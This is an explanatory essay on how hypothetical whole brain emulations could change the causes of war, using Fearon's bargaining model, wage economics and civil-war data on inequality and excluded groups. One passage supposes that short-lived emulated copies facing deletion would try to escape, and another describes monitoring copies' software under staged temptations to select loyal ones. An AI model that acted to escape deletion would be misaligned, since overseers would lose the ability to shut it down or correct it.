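# How whole brain emulation could affect the causes of armed conflict

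## Whole brain emulation and the standard explanations of war

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would run a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes it as one-to-one modelling of the brain's function, faithful enough that the software acts much as the brain's owner would. Writers use "emulation" for both the software and the mind it produces. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but researchers have simulated the nervous systems of a roundworm, a fruit fly and a mouse to various degrees. Guesses for the first human emulation range from mid-century to several hundred years from now, or never.

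A few philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked how emulated minds would affect the chances of war. They start from the fact that software can do things no soldier, worker or voter has ever done, such as copy itself overnight. Whether these abilities would lead to fighting depends on why people fight, and political science has a standard way of posing that question.

### From a brain to a running program

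Whole brain emulation would take three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain's structure in detail, most likely by imaging preserved tissue slice by slice with high-resolution microscopy, which would destroy the original. Software would then turn the images into a model of which neurons connect to which, how strong each connection is, and how each cell responds to the signals it receives. Finally, a computer would run the model, feed it sights and sounds from a robot or virtual body, and send its responses back to that body.

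Whole brain emulation does not require understanding how the brain thinks, just as someone can copy a computer program without being able to read its code. The hard part is knowing how much detail is enough. If connections and firing patterns are enough, electron microscopes may already have the necessary resolution. If thought depends on molecular events inside the synapse, such a scan would miss them and the copy would fail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called emulation a "future, hypothetical technology" and acknowledged that some people are convinced it is impossible.

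Most questions about war don't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. Shulman (2010) sets the issue aside in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that software close enough to a human in function could take over almost any mental work, whether or not it feels anything. An emulation that plans campaigns and designs weapons would change the balance of power either way. People's beliefs about its feelings matter more, because those beliefs would shape how they treat it.

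### What a mind gains and loses by being software

The first difference is that emulations can be copied. Once one is running, a second needs only another computer. Shulman expects copies to quickly outnumber humans and do nearly every job more cheaply, which would push wages down towards the cost of renting the hardware. A state that now needs about twenty years to raise an officer or an engineer could instead copy one good emulation onto as many machines as it needed.

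An emulation with enough hardware could think faster than the person it came from, because neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second while processors switch billions of times. At a thousand times human speed, one calendar week would contain about nineteen years of thought. Human leaders facing such minds in a crisis might have no time to deliberate or negotiate. On scarce or slow computers, however, an emulation would think more slowly than people. Gizmodo, reporting on Sandberg's work, raised the question of whether emulations would have a right to run in real time so that they could take part in the society around them.

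An emulation could also save its state and restart from it later. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a technical roadmap for the field, mentions backup copies as one of the attractions for individuals. Shulman describes an industrial use in which an employer saves a worker at peak alertness, then starts a fresh copy from that state for each short task. He estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. He also notes that, on some philosophical views of personal identity, being killed and restored from last night's backup is no worse than waking after a night of carousing with no memory of it.

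Raising productivity with short-lived copies requires deleting each one so that the next can use its machine. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Editing emulations is more speculative. Shulman imagines programmers altering them to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to produce impaired or mentally ill minds and a few to produce better workers. The experimenter would keep the better workers and delete the rest. An owner could select for loyalty in a similar way, by putting copies of a candidate through staged temptations, monitoring their software as they decided, and staffing an army or police force with copies of the version that passed.

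Unlike a human, however, an emulation exists only while a computer runs it, and whoever controls the computer can copy, slow, edit or erase the mind inside. A virus could wipe out a population of emulations and leave the machines intact for the attacker to use. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that much of the danger depends on whether owners can in practice enforce their property rights in processor time. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can, but expect it to be more destabilising for relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

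Some of the six properties are more likely to hold than others. The ability to copy, save and delete an emulation follows almost directly from its being a program, as does its need for hardware. High speed requires computers well beyond the minimum needed to run an emulation. Useful editing requires knowledge of the brain that the scan-and-copy approach was supposed to make unnecessary, so an argument that relies on edited soldiers requires much stronger assumptions than one that relies on copied soldiers.

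### The proposed drivers of war

The economist Robin Hanson wrote the founding essay on a society of copied minds in 1994 and expanded it into a book-length forecast in 2016. Shulman's paper borrows his main tools, wage theory and population economics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of several routes to minds far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to the book, lists the others as artificial intelligence, enhancement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the ethical questions, from the treatment of emulated animals to the creation and use of emulated people, and asks how they should affect policy. According to *Can software suffer?*, the publisher's announcement of the article, it also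 discusses the risk of human extinction.

Writers on emulation have put forward a fairly long list of ways in which it could bring war closer:

- greater inequality, and human anger at falling wages and at the growing power of emulations;
- new forms of racism, xenophobia and religious prejudice;
- struggles for power, and an arms race before the first emulation runs, driven by the advantage of striking first;
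- emulations with strong loyalties and a willingness to die;
- crises that move too fast for human leaders;
- distrust among emulations, with defensive preparations that look like offensive ones.

Most of the proposed drivers of conflict are familiar from human wars, and the claim is that emulation would make them larger or faster. But societies live with inequality, prejudice and rivalry for generations without fighting, so an explanation must also show how each driver would lead to war.

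### Kinds of war, and causes as against triggers

"War" here includes interstate war, civil war, and possible wars between emulations and humans or among emulations. In interstate war, which is fought between governments, emulation would matter mainly as a source of strength, providing more workers, faster planners and officers who can be in many places at once. In civil war, which is fought between a government and an organised group inside the same state, emulation might matter more through its effects on wages, status and the value of whatever the rebels could seize.

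A conflict between humans and emulations would resemble interstate war if the emulations governed a territory, and would look more like a revolt if they lived on machines in a country they didn't govern. The difference matters because it affects whether anyone can enforce the peace. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that the central government of a well-ordered state can punish those who use organised violence, while no agency can credibly do the same to states, a condition political scientists call anarchy. An emulation that could sue over stolen processor time would be in roughly the same position as a citizen, but one that the law treated as property would face its owner under something closer to anarchy, even in a peaceful country with good courts.

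Here, a cause of war is a condition that makes war more likely across many possible crises, while a trigger is the event that starts a particular crisis. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 was a trigger. European leaders' belief that attacking first would bring a large advantage was at least a possible cause. Fearon observes that the same governments had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, so this belief cannot by itself explain why war began when it did, but it can help explain why this crisis ended in a general war.

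Almost all arguments about emulation and war concern underlying causes. They don't need to predict what incident would start a war over copied minds, which nobody can do. They should be judged on whether they show that emulation would make a crisis harder to settle once it had begun.

### The bargaining model

Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Both would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war produced. A good explanation of war has to account for what stopped them from agreeing, and Fearon argues that many popular explanations don't.

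His model makes the point exact. Two sides, A and B, dispute something whose total value is 1; it may help to think of territory, with *x* as the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *cA* and costs B an amount *cB*, in the same units as the prize. If both are neutral towards risk, the expected value of war is

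- for A: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *cA* = *p* − *cA*
- for B: 1 − *p* − *cB*

A prefers a settlement to war when *x* is greater than *p* − *cA*. B receives 1 − *x*, so it prefers the settlement when 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *cB*, or equivalently when *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the combined cost of the war, so as long as fighting is costly for both sides, there is always a settlement they both prefer.

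In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over how to divide $100. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum in a war, and fighting would cost each side $20, so war is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither side will accept less than $30, and any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war.

Emulation could make war cheaper or make one side stronger. In the example, the first change narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war and the second shifts it, but neither eliminates it. Suppose copies and machines replace soldiers, and the cost of fighting falls from $20 to $5 a side. War is then worth $45 to each side, and the range shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. Suppose instead that costs stay at $20 but A acquires a large emulated workforce and its chance of victory rises to 80 per cent. The range moves to $60–$100, so B must accept a much worse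 settlement to avoid war.

Higher stakes act like lower costs, because the model measures costs relative to what the sides could gain. If the prize doubles to $200 while a war still costs each side $20, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows from 30–70 per cent of the prize to 40–60 per cent. If emulation made some resource enormously valuable, that alone would not make it worth fighting over, because dividing it peacefully would also be worth more.

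The result needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side may prefer a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain. Fearon compares leaders with that preference to compulsive gamblers and suggests that leaders generally don't have it, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the disputed thing must be divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains much, since states can pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have reportedly used them to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the issue cannot be split.

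Disputes over processor time are probably easier to settle peacefully than disputes over the status of emulations, because owners can divide processor time by the hour. It is harder to compromise on whether emulations count as persons or may vote, although human societies have reached many unsatisfactory compromises about status.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

One of Fearon's two main explanations for why bargaining fails, even if a deal always exists, is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Each side knows things about its own forces, plans and resolve that the other does not, and does better in bargaining if the other overestimates its strength or determination.

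In the earlier $100 dispute, suppose A is unsure how much a war would cost B. If the cost is $20, B will accept a division that gives A up to $70. If it is only $5, B will fight rather than let A have more than $55. A can safely demand $55, or demand $70 and risk a war that is worth $30 to it. Demanding $70 has the higher average payoff if A thinks there is more than a 62.5 per cent chance that B's cost is $20. A would then run a risk of war of up to 37.5 per cent, even though both sides are rational.

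A would learn nothing by asking B whether it will fight, because a B with little to lose from war would truthfully say yes, and a B with a lot to lose would give the same answer. Fearon sees this pattern in July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A can learn more from actions that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising an army, but these actions also make war more likely.

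The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the same problem with estimates of strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance, provided it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100 per cent, largely because Japan knew things about its own untested army and about Russian weaknesses that Russia did not. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by telling Russia what it knew, since Russia had no reason to believe a boast and any proof would have revealed the plan of attack.

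Emulation could make this problem worse by making military strength harder to judge. A human army has to recruit, train and move, and foreign observers can count much of it. A building full of computers looks the same from outside whether it runs payroll software or ten thousand emulated staff officers, and the number of emulations could change in an afternoon. Like Japan in 1904, an emulated force would also have no battle record for others to judge it by. These are inferences from the model and from the nature of software, since there is no emulated army to study.

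Shulman makes the best argument in the other direction. He proposes that two distrustful states, each governed by its own lineage of emulations, could police a treaty with joint teams of copies drawn from both. Each team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. Any member could raise the alarm on its own, but could otherwise send only short, public messages. The operators would periodically restore the whole team to a saved state, erasing any secrets it had learned, which is not possible with human inspectors. A country could then admit inspectors without revealing its defence plans to an enemy. However, the scheme relies on computers that neither side can tamper with, and Eckersley and Sandberg treat that kind of security as an open question.

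### Promises that will not hold

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two sides may fully agree on their relative strength and on which bargains would suit them both, and still fight because one of them could not be trusted to keep the bargain later. Under anarchy, no third party can enforce it.

The commitment problem takes several forms. In pre-emptive war, the advantage of attacking first is so large that neither side can trust the other to wait. In preventive war, a declining side fights now because the rising side cannot commit to staying moderate once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the terms of the future peace more than a future attack. The problem can also arise when the two sides are disputing a source of strength, because a side that gives some of it away will be weaker in later bargaining. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia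 during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. In a world of emulations, computing hardware would also be a source of strength, because whoever received more of it could run more workers and soldiers.

Powell traces all of these to one mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can make bargaining break down. Emulation is more directly relevant to this mechanism than to any other part of the theory. Shulman, drawing on Hanson's growth models, considers economies that double in a matter of weeks. If one country ran emulations and its rival did not, the balance of power between them could shift more in a few months than it usually does in decades. The doubling time comes from economic models, and nobody has observed growth that fast, so the strength of this link depends heavily on whether growth would be so rapid and whether rivals would lag far behind.

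Fearon deliberately leaves out of the bargaining model leaders who reason badly and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses. He considers the second group very important in practice. Prejudice against emulations, or theirs against humans, would be a form of bad reasoning, and a ruler whose army consisted of replaceable copies would be an extreme member of the second group. The model also treats each side as a single actor, which suits a government better than a loose rebellion. It can still apply to disputes that don't involve states. Fearon notes that the same logic appears in research on lawsuits, where the parties pay for a trial although a settlement would leave both better off.

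### Evidence about a technology that does not exist

No one can observe an emulation or count the wars that emulations have caused, so the claims in this literature rest on weaker support, some of it more trustworthy than the rest.

Part of the argument is deductive. Fearon's result about the bargaining range follows from its assumptions, so it will hold for emulated parties if the assumptions hold for them. Such a deduction can show that a mechanism is possible and the direction of its effect, but not its size. For example, we could deduce that emulation would lower the cost of war for one side without knowing whether the change is large enough to matter.

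If wars have tended to follow sudden shifts of power among human states, that is some reason to expect them to follow sudden shifts caused by emulation. The analogy holds only where the mechanisms are similar, and in places they differ. For example, much of what is known about soldiers' behaviour comes from people who could die only once, whereas emulated soldiers could be restored from copies. Fearon uses history to check that a mechanism he has already worked out is plausible, and history can do little more than that for emulation.

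A third kind of evidence concerns things that exist now. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, which researchers can study on present-day machines. Researchers can partly study attitudes too. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys the traveller's body while building a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer took the view that the traveller dies. The result suggests that some people might accept replacement by a copy without regarding it as death, but philosophers' opinions about an imaginary traveller are weak evidence of how soldiers would act under the threat of deletion.

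## Inequality of income and wealth

Emulation might lead to war by making some people far richer than others. This would widen vertical inequality (inequality between individuals or households in a society), which could breed grievance and then organised violence. The claim that emulation would widen inequality rests on economic theory. Researchers studying past civil wars have so far found little sign of a link between vertical inequality and violence.

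### How copying drives down wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind either way whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She agrees because the copy could earn a lawyer's wages. It wouldn't need savings, since it could borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. She would agree to further copies for the same reason, until pay fell to the lowest level she would accept on a copy's behalf.

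Suppose contract lawyers earn $50 an hour and a computer that can run an emulated lawyer rents for $10 an hour. The first copy earns $40 an hour more than it costs, so people make more copies. As the copies compete for clients, the wage falls to $40 and then $30, but making another copy is still profitable. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage reaches about $10, and a human lawyer who wants the same work has to match that price. There may be more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them could be copies of one person.

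Even if most emulations refused such terms, a few willing ones would be enough to produce the same result, provided that nobody stops them from copying themselves and that the copies are too numerous to agree to keep wages up. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson puts the wage at the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. Training adds little to the wage when many copies share its cost. If training costs $1 million and there are 10,000 copies, each has to recover $100, or five cents an hour over a 2,000-hour working year.

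Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the argument into a standard growth model:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

Here *Y* is output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour, *M* ordinary computers and *K* all other capital, such as factories and education. A competitive wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is α × *Y*/*L*. While only humans can do human work, *L* grows slowly and wages rise with output per person. Once machines can do it too, *L* includes them, and investors keep adding machine workers until each earns only enough to cover the interest on its computer and the computer's loss of value. From then on, wages follow the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, the lawyers' $10 becomes $5 after two years and $2.50 after four.

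In Hanson's model, with parameters he considers conservative, annual growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. In another version, people will pay extra to be served by a real human, and human wages rise with the economy again even though machines do most of the work.

Other things could slow the fall in wages. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Minimum wages might help too, but he told io9 that firms would evade them with hidden copies, and that places with such laws would lose business to places without them. Artificial intelligence could lower wages by the same basic mechanism. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that the supply of labour could grow faster than the supply of things like railways, so that each extra worker would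 add less. If purpose-built AI stays cheaper than emulation for cognitive work, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects, the cost of AI rather than of emulations would determine wages.

### Who gains and who loses

People who own capital benefit, because total wealth grows while labour gets cheaper. In Hanson's model, a person who keeps a fixed share of all capital can grow rapidly richer while wages fall towards zero. Owners of computers should do especially well while hardware is scarce, since they can charge more for a machine than it costs to build.

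Hanson thinks that if scanning a brain is expensive, or the first emulations run very fast, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. The copies of one person could together own a great deal while each lived on very little. He also argues that delaying emulation would make this inequality worse, because cheaper computers would give the first few minds a bigger head start over everyone else.

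People who live by their wages and own little would lose out. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need stocks, bonds, real estate or patents to survive, and that those without them "may or may not get charity from other humans". Emulations might offer these people charity in the form of a chance to become emulations too.

Writers disagree about how an ordinary human would live. Bostrom, as quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, suggests that most might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins of an emulated society. The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing the book on Econlib (2016), compares emulations to rank-and-file workers and humans to shareholders, and concludes that humans would have a great life. His comparison works only for humans who own shares, whereas the argument about war concerns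 those who don't.

Counting emulations makes society look far more unequal, with a small class of human owners and an enormous population of workers near subsistence. Hanson notes that sharply segregated economic classes have rebelled in the past. But he does not predict that falling wages will cause war, and he sees no clear military implications of emulation apart from the general dangers of sudden change.

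### What past civil wars show about inequality

The usual measure of vertical inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. If inequality leads to civil war, countries about to enter a civil war should tend to have higher coefficients than countries that stay at peace.

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, tested whether civil wars were more likely to start where inequality was higher, using data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999. They counted 79 civil wars, defined as conflicts that caused at least 1,000 combat-related deaths a year, with each side suffering at least 5 per cent of them. They then estimated the chance that a war would start in each five-year period. The average income Gini was 0.410 in periods when a war began and 0.406 in peaceful ones. Land ownership was,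 if anything, slightly more equal where war began. In regressions that also included repression and ethnic and religious divisions, neither kind of inequality was close to statistically significant.

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, used a longer period, 1945 to 1999, and a looser definition that required 1,000 deaths over a whole conflict. They counted 127 civil wars and again found no significant effect of income inequality. Their inequality data were poor and covered only 108 of 161 countries, so they concluded only that there appears to be no powerful relationship across countries. Missing data are a problem for both studies because the countries without figures tend to be poor and war-torn.

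Poverty mattered far more than inequality. Average income in Collier and Hoeffler's data was $1,645 per person where war began and $4,219 where it did not. Fearon and Laitin estimate that an otherwise typical country had an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade if it was among the poorest tenth, and a 1 per cent chance if it was among the richest.

These results mainly concern whether grievances lead to violence. They don't show that people accept inequality calmly, because neither study measured how people felt about it. Fearon and Laitin argue that grievances are too common to distinguish countries that have civil wars from those that don't. An insurgency may need only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters, so it can start without widespread anger. Many societies where anger is widespread never have an insurgency.

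Later research is divided. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, extended the data to 2004 and again found little evidence for explanations based on motive. They proposed instead that wars break out where rebellion is feasible. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, argued that results about individual incomes are not grounds for dismissing grievance, because inequality between groups may matter even when inequality between individuals does not. Research using local income estimates has found more outbreaks of fighting in very poor areas and some evidence that inequality also raises the risk, so national averages may have hidden part of the effect.

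All of this research is also limited as evidence about emulation, because no country in the data had an enormously productive economy in which human labour was almost worthless. A weak relationship over the ordinary range of inequality is some reason to doubt that a moderate increase would cause war, but it is poor evidence about the much larger increase that such an economy could bring.

### Rich governments and poor citizens

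In the countries these researchers studied, high average income usually meant both well-paid workers and a capable government. With emulation, output per human would rise sharply, but people without assets could earn almost nothing, so a country could have a capable government without well-paid workers. The effect on armed conflict would depend heavily on whether high wages or capable government had been preventing it.

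Collier and Hoeffler emphasise the earnings a recruit gives up by joining a rebellion. Where earnings are low, rebels can raise an army cheaply. Their example is the Russian civil war, in which the Red and White armies had four million desertions. Most recruits were peasants, and they deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because their labour was worth most at harvest time. On this view, emulation would make rebellion easier by leaving millions of people with little income to lose by joining.

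Fearon and Laitin think average income matters mostly because it reflects the strength of the police, the army and the administration. A government that could tax an emulated economy and staff its police force with copies would be very strong, and on this view its poor citizens would rarely rebel. Average income predicted war better than the share of young men in school did, which fits their view, but they admit that they could not cleanly separate the two explanations.

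Their account of guerrilla war also suggests that poor humans would be at a severe disadvantage. Rebels usually start out much weaker than the government and survive by hiding, and a government that knew who and where they were could destroy them fairly easily. Emulated analysts working for a few dollars an hour might make this information much easier to get, although the government would still need local informants.

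Rebels can still raise money when people at home are poor. Collier and Hoeffler list three common sources: extortion from natural resources, donations from emigrants, and support from hostile governments. The government of Southern Rhodesia, for example, helped launch the Renamo rebellion in Mozambique. A state that grew rich from emulated labour could easily afford to fund a rebellion in a rival country. The risk of conflict in a country with many poor, angry people may then depend as much on its neighbours as on its own level of inequality.

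### Sharing the gains

Hanson argues that a society could adopt emulation and leave almost everyone better off, because total wealth should rise. If voters forced politicians to act, he would rather they tax emulations and copying than ban them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out.

Growth at the rate in his later model would soon make this cheap. Suppose wages made up $60 of every $100 of income before emulation and, in the worst case, all of them vanished at once. With output doubling every 18 months, replacing the lost wages would take 30 per cent of output after the first doubling but less than 1 per cent after nine years. The political difficulty would come at the beginning, when the payments would take a large share of output and many people had just lost their livelihoods. If growth were much slower than the model predicts, that period would last much longer.

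Small holdings of capital could have the same effect. A household with $1,000 a year from investments would receive $64,000 after the same nine years if it kept its share of the world's capital. *Superintelligence 18*, part of the online study guide to Bostrom's book, makes this argument in reply to his picture of poor rentiers. It argues that humans should do quite well if they have some investments, keep most of their property and don't multiply too fast, and it does not consider the risks on these points very large. But keeping a constant share of capital in a fast-growing economy means reinvesting much of the return, which would be hardest for households that have no wages and need that return to live on.

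Hanson suggests that workers could prepare by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He warns that people may choose not to and may later demand that politicians repair the damage. Politicians would then have to work out who had lost, and he concedes that political systems have often failed to find deals that compensate losers. If each copy counts as a person, a tax on emulations would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hanson also warns that especially heavy taxes on emulations could endanger the peace.

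Borders may be the greater obstacle to redistribution. Hanson told io9 that if most human-dominated jurisdictions are cautious about the first emulations, the new economy will grow in the few places that welcome them, and those places will soon dominate the world. Most of the taxable wealth would then be in a handful of countries, while most of the people who had lost their wages would live elsewhere. The governments of those few countries could tax the wealth to support their own poor, but nobody could force them to support the poor in other countries.

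### When a government can do without its people

Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives a government reason to keep its population reasonably content. A government that ran its economy and army on emulations would have less reason to do so.

The nearest existing case is a state funded by oil. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a typical country had a 10 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, and that the same country would have had a 21 per cent chance as an oil exporter. They suggest that rulers with oil money have less need to build an administration that can collect taxes throughout society, so the state is weaker than one would expect from its income. They also suggest that oil makes control of the government more valuable.

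Only the second reason carries over easily to emulation. A government with cheap emulated officials could easily keep a large administration, even if it didn't need one to raise money. Collier and Hoeffler add that a government may become too well financed for rebels to challenge, and cite Saudi Arabia. They found that the risk of war rises with dependence on commodity exports until these reach about a third of the economy, and then falls. Fearon and Laitin found no effect of commodity exports in general, so the pattern is uncertain. Oil states also rely on human soldiers, so they are a poor guide to a country that doesn't.

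In the bargaining model, a population that can no longer strike or mutiny is weaker and should expect a worse settlement, possibly a miserable one, but weakness alone doesn't cause war. The danger comes earlier, while the government still needs people's work and military service but everyone can see that it soon won't. Citizens would then have little reason to trust a promise of generous payments for life, because nothing would force a later government to keep it. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, and it gives citizens a reason to revolt while they still can.

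Handing out shares in the emulated economy early would be more convincing than promising a yearly payment, because a government that changed its mind would have to seize the shares rather than just stop paying. But the value of the shares would depend on the courts that protected them and, as Eckersley and Sandberg stress, on the security of the computers that earned the money.

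## Marginalised groups

A marginalised group is one whose members lack power, rights or status that other people in the same society have. Its members are often poor, but a well-paid foreign resident may also have no vote. Some poor people are not marginalised in this sense, such as a farmer who belongs to the ethnic group that runs the country. Emulation could further weaken the link between income and status, since an emulated surgeon might do highly valued work and still be somebody's property.

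Political scientists study marginalisation as part of horizontal inequality, meaning inequality of wealth, power or status between groups. There is considerably stronger evidence linking civil war to this kind of inequality than to income inequality between individuals. Emulation might marginalise humans who lose their work and influence, communities that reject the technology on religious or moral grounds, and emulations if the law treats them as property. The risk of conflict would depend partly on how closely these groups resemble those that have rebelled in the past.

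### Which groups have rebelled

In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) drew on nearly a hundred experts to classify ethnic groups around the world by their leaders' access to executive power, such as the presidency, the cabinet and senior army posts. They included a group if an organisation claimed to represent it in national politics or if the state discriminated against it. They then counted rebellions in each group's name between 1946 and 2005 that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The data cover 29,519 group-years (one group observed for one year) and 146 outbreaks.

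Groups shut out of central government began rebellions in 0.66 per cent of group-years, compared with 0.23 per cent for groups inside it. Leaving out groups that controlled the government alone, which by definition could not rebel against it, raises the second figure to 0.33 per cent. But after adjusting for group size, past conflict, population and national income, Cederman, Wimmer and Min found excluded groups about three times as likely to rebel.

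| Group's position | Chance that a rebellion begins in a given year |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34% |
| Runs its own region only | 0.24% |
| Powerless | 0.60% |
| Actively discriminated against | 0.93% |
| Has declared its own territory independent | 3.99% |

The last figure is high partly because every group in that category took part in violence at some point. The figure for groups that ran their own region is more informative. Those groups had no share of central power, yet they rebelled about as rarely as groups in government.

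Losing power raised the risk of rebellion even more than lacking it did. A group whose leaders had lost power within the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel, and a group that had fought before was 2.4 times as likely. Larger excluded groups rebelled more often, presumably because they had more recruits and money.

Cederman and colleagues (2011) estimated each group's wealth by laying a map of local economic output over a map of where the groups lived. Groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight. In Yugoslavia, for example, the Slovenes and Croats were relatively rich and the Kosovo Albanians were among the poorest. Exclusion from power raised the risk at any level of wealth. The main results rest on only 42 outbreaks of conflict and one year of economic data, and wealth had an effect only in conflicts over territory. The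 study also left out groups spread across a whole country, and people who lose their jobs to emulations might well be spread out in this way.

Rebellion is rare even among excluded groups. At a rate of 0.66 per cent a year, a group would have a roughly even chance of going a century without rebelling.

### Whether exclusion comes first

A government might exclude a group because it already expects trouble from it, so exclusion and rebellion could be correlated even if exclusion did not cause rebellion. To address this problem, *Who Inherits the State?*, a study of former colonies, uses differences in how colonial empires ruled to predict which groups would be in government at independence. Those differences should have little to do with which groups were likely to rebel later. By this estimate, earlier research understated how much inclusion reduces conflict.

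Case histories are more mixed. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examines 15 major civil wars that began after the Cold War and involved excluded groups. In nine of them, the excluded group first organised against its exclusion, the government did not consistently meet its demands, and war followed. In the other six, fighting began first and the exclusion tended to result from it. Because all 15 cases ended in war, they can't show how often exclusion does not lead to war.

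In the nine wars that fitted the theory, governments either attacked whole communities or wavered between concessions and repression. Both responses were typical of states too weak to identify the actual dissidents. Emulated analysts and police might help such states identify them, which could prevent a civil war without making the excluded group any better off.

### Humans who lose work and influence

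People whose wages collapsed because of emulation would lose status, perhaps quickly. But the research measures political power, so unemployed people with representatives in the cabinet would not count as excluded, however poor they were. They would become more like the excluded groups in the data if the government stopped needing their support or if emulations could outvote them.

Workers displaced by emulations might not see themselves as a group. Redundant accountants in Lagos and Leeds would share a grievance but not a religion, culture or sense of common ancestry. "Human" has never been much of a political identity because there has been nobody else to exclude, though it could become one once emulations exist. A more likely danger is that the losses would follow existing divisions. If one ethnic group owned most of the data centres and another supplied most of the displaced workers,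 emulation would add to an ordinary horizontal inequality, and the findings on ethnic groups would apply fairly directly.

Displaced humans would start out well organised, with unions, parties, churches and friends in the army. Some of the most dangerous might still hold senior posts. In Togo, President Eyadéma had long favoured his own Kabré group in the army and administration. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991. Although his group remained the senior partner, he and his allies in the army launched a coup later that year. Human generals who had to share command with emulated officers might react similarly, and they would already have weapons. The comparison is loose, and Cederman and colleagues found only one other case in which a group in government fought soon after losing power, a 1984 coup in Cameroon.

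### Communities that reject emulation

Religious communities already have the identity and organisation that displaced workers might lack. A congregation has leaders, money, a place to meet and a shared view of right and wrong. Its members would not be excluded at first, because they could refuse to be scanned and otherwise live as before. That could change if schools, courts and employers required everyone to treat emulations as persons, or if believers found themselves permanently outvoted by minds they did not regard as alive. The low rate of rebellion among groups that run their own regions suggests that local self-government might keep the peace, at least for communities that live close together.

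In four studies reported in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018), people read about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer and then judged the act. People who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. People familiar with science fiction approved of it more. So did people who were more anxious about death or who condemned suicide more strongly, which suggests that they saw uploading as a way to stay alive. *The Dark Path to Eternal Life*, a 2021 follow-up by Laakasuo and colleagues, found more approval among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain. If Machiavellian people were also more likely to volunteer for uploading, opponents would have some reason to distrust the first emulations.

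Survey respondents risk nothing by condemning a fictional scientist, and several things would have to happen before such disapproval led to war. The people who disapprove would have to see themselves as a wronged group, blame the government, organise, and fail to get what they wanted peacefully. Some would then have to take up arms. Even actual discrimination often does not lead people to do so. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* reviews research on religious minorities, which found that discrimination produces grievances but that these do not automatically turn into violence.

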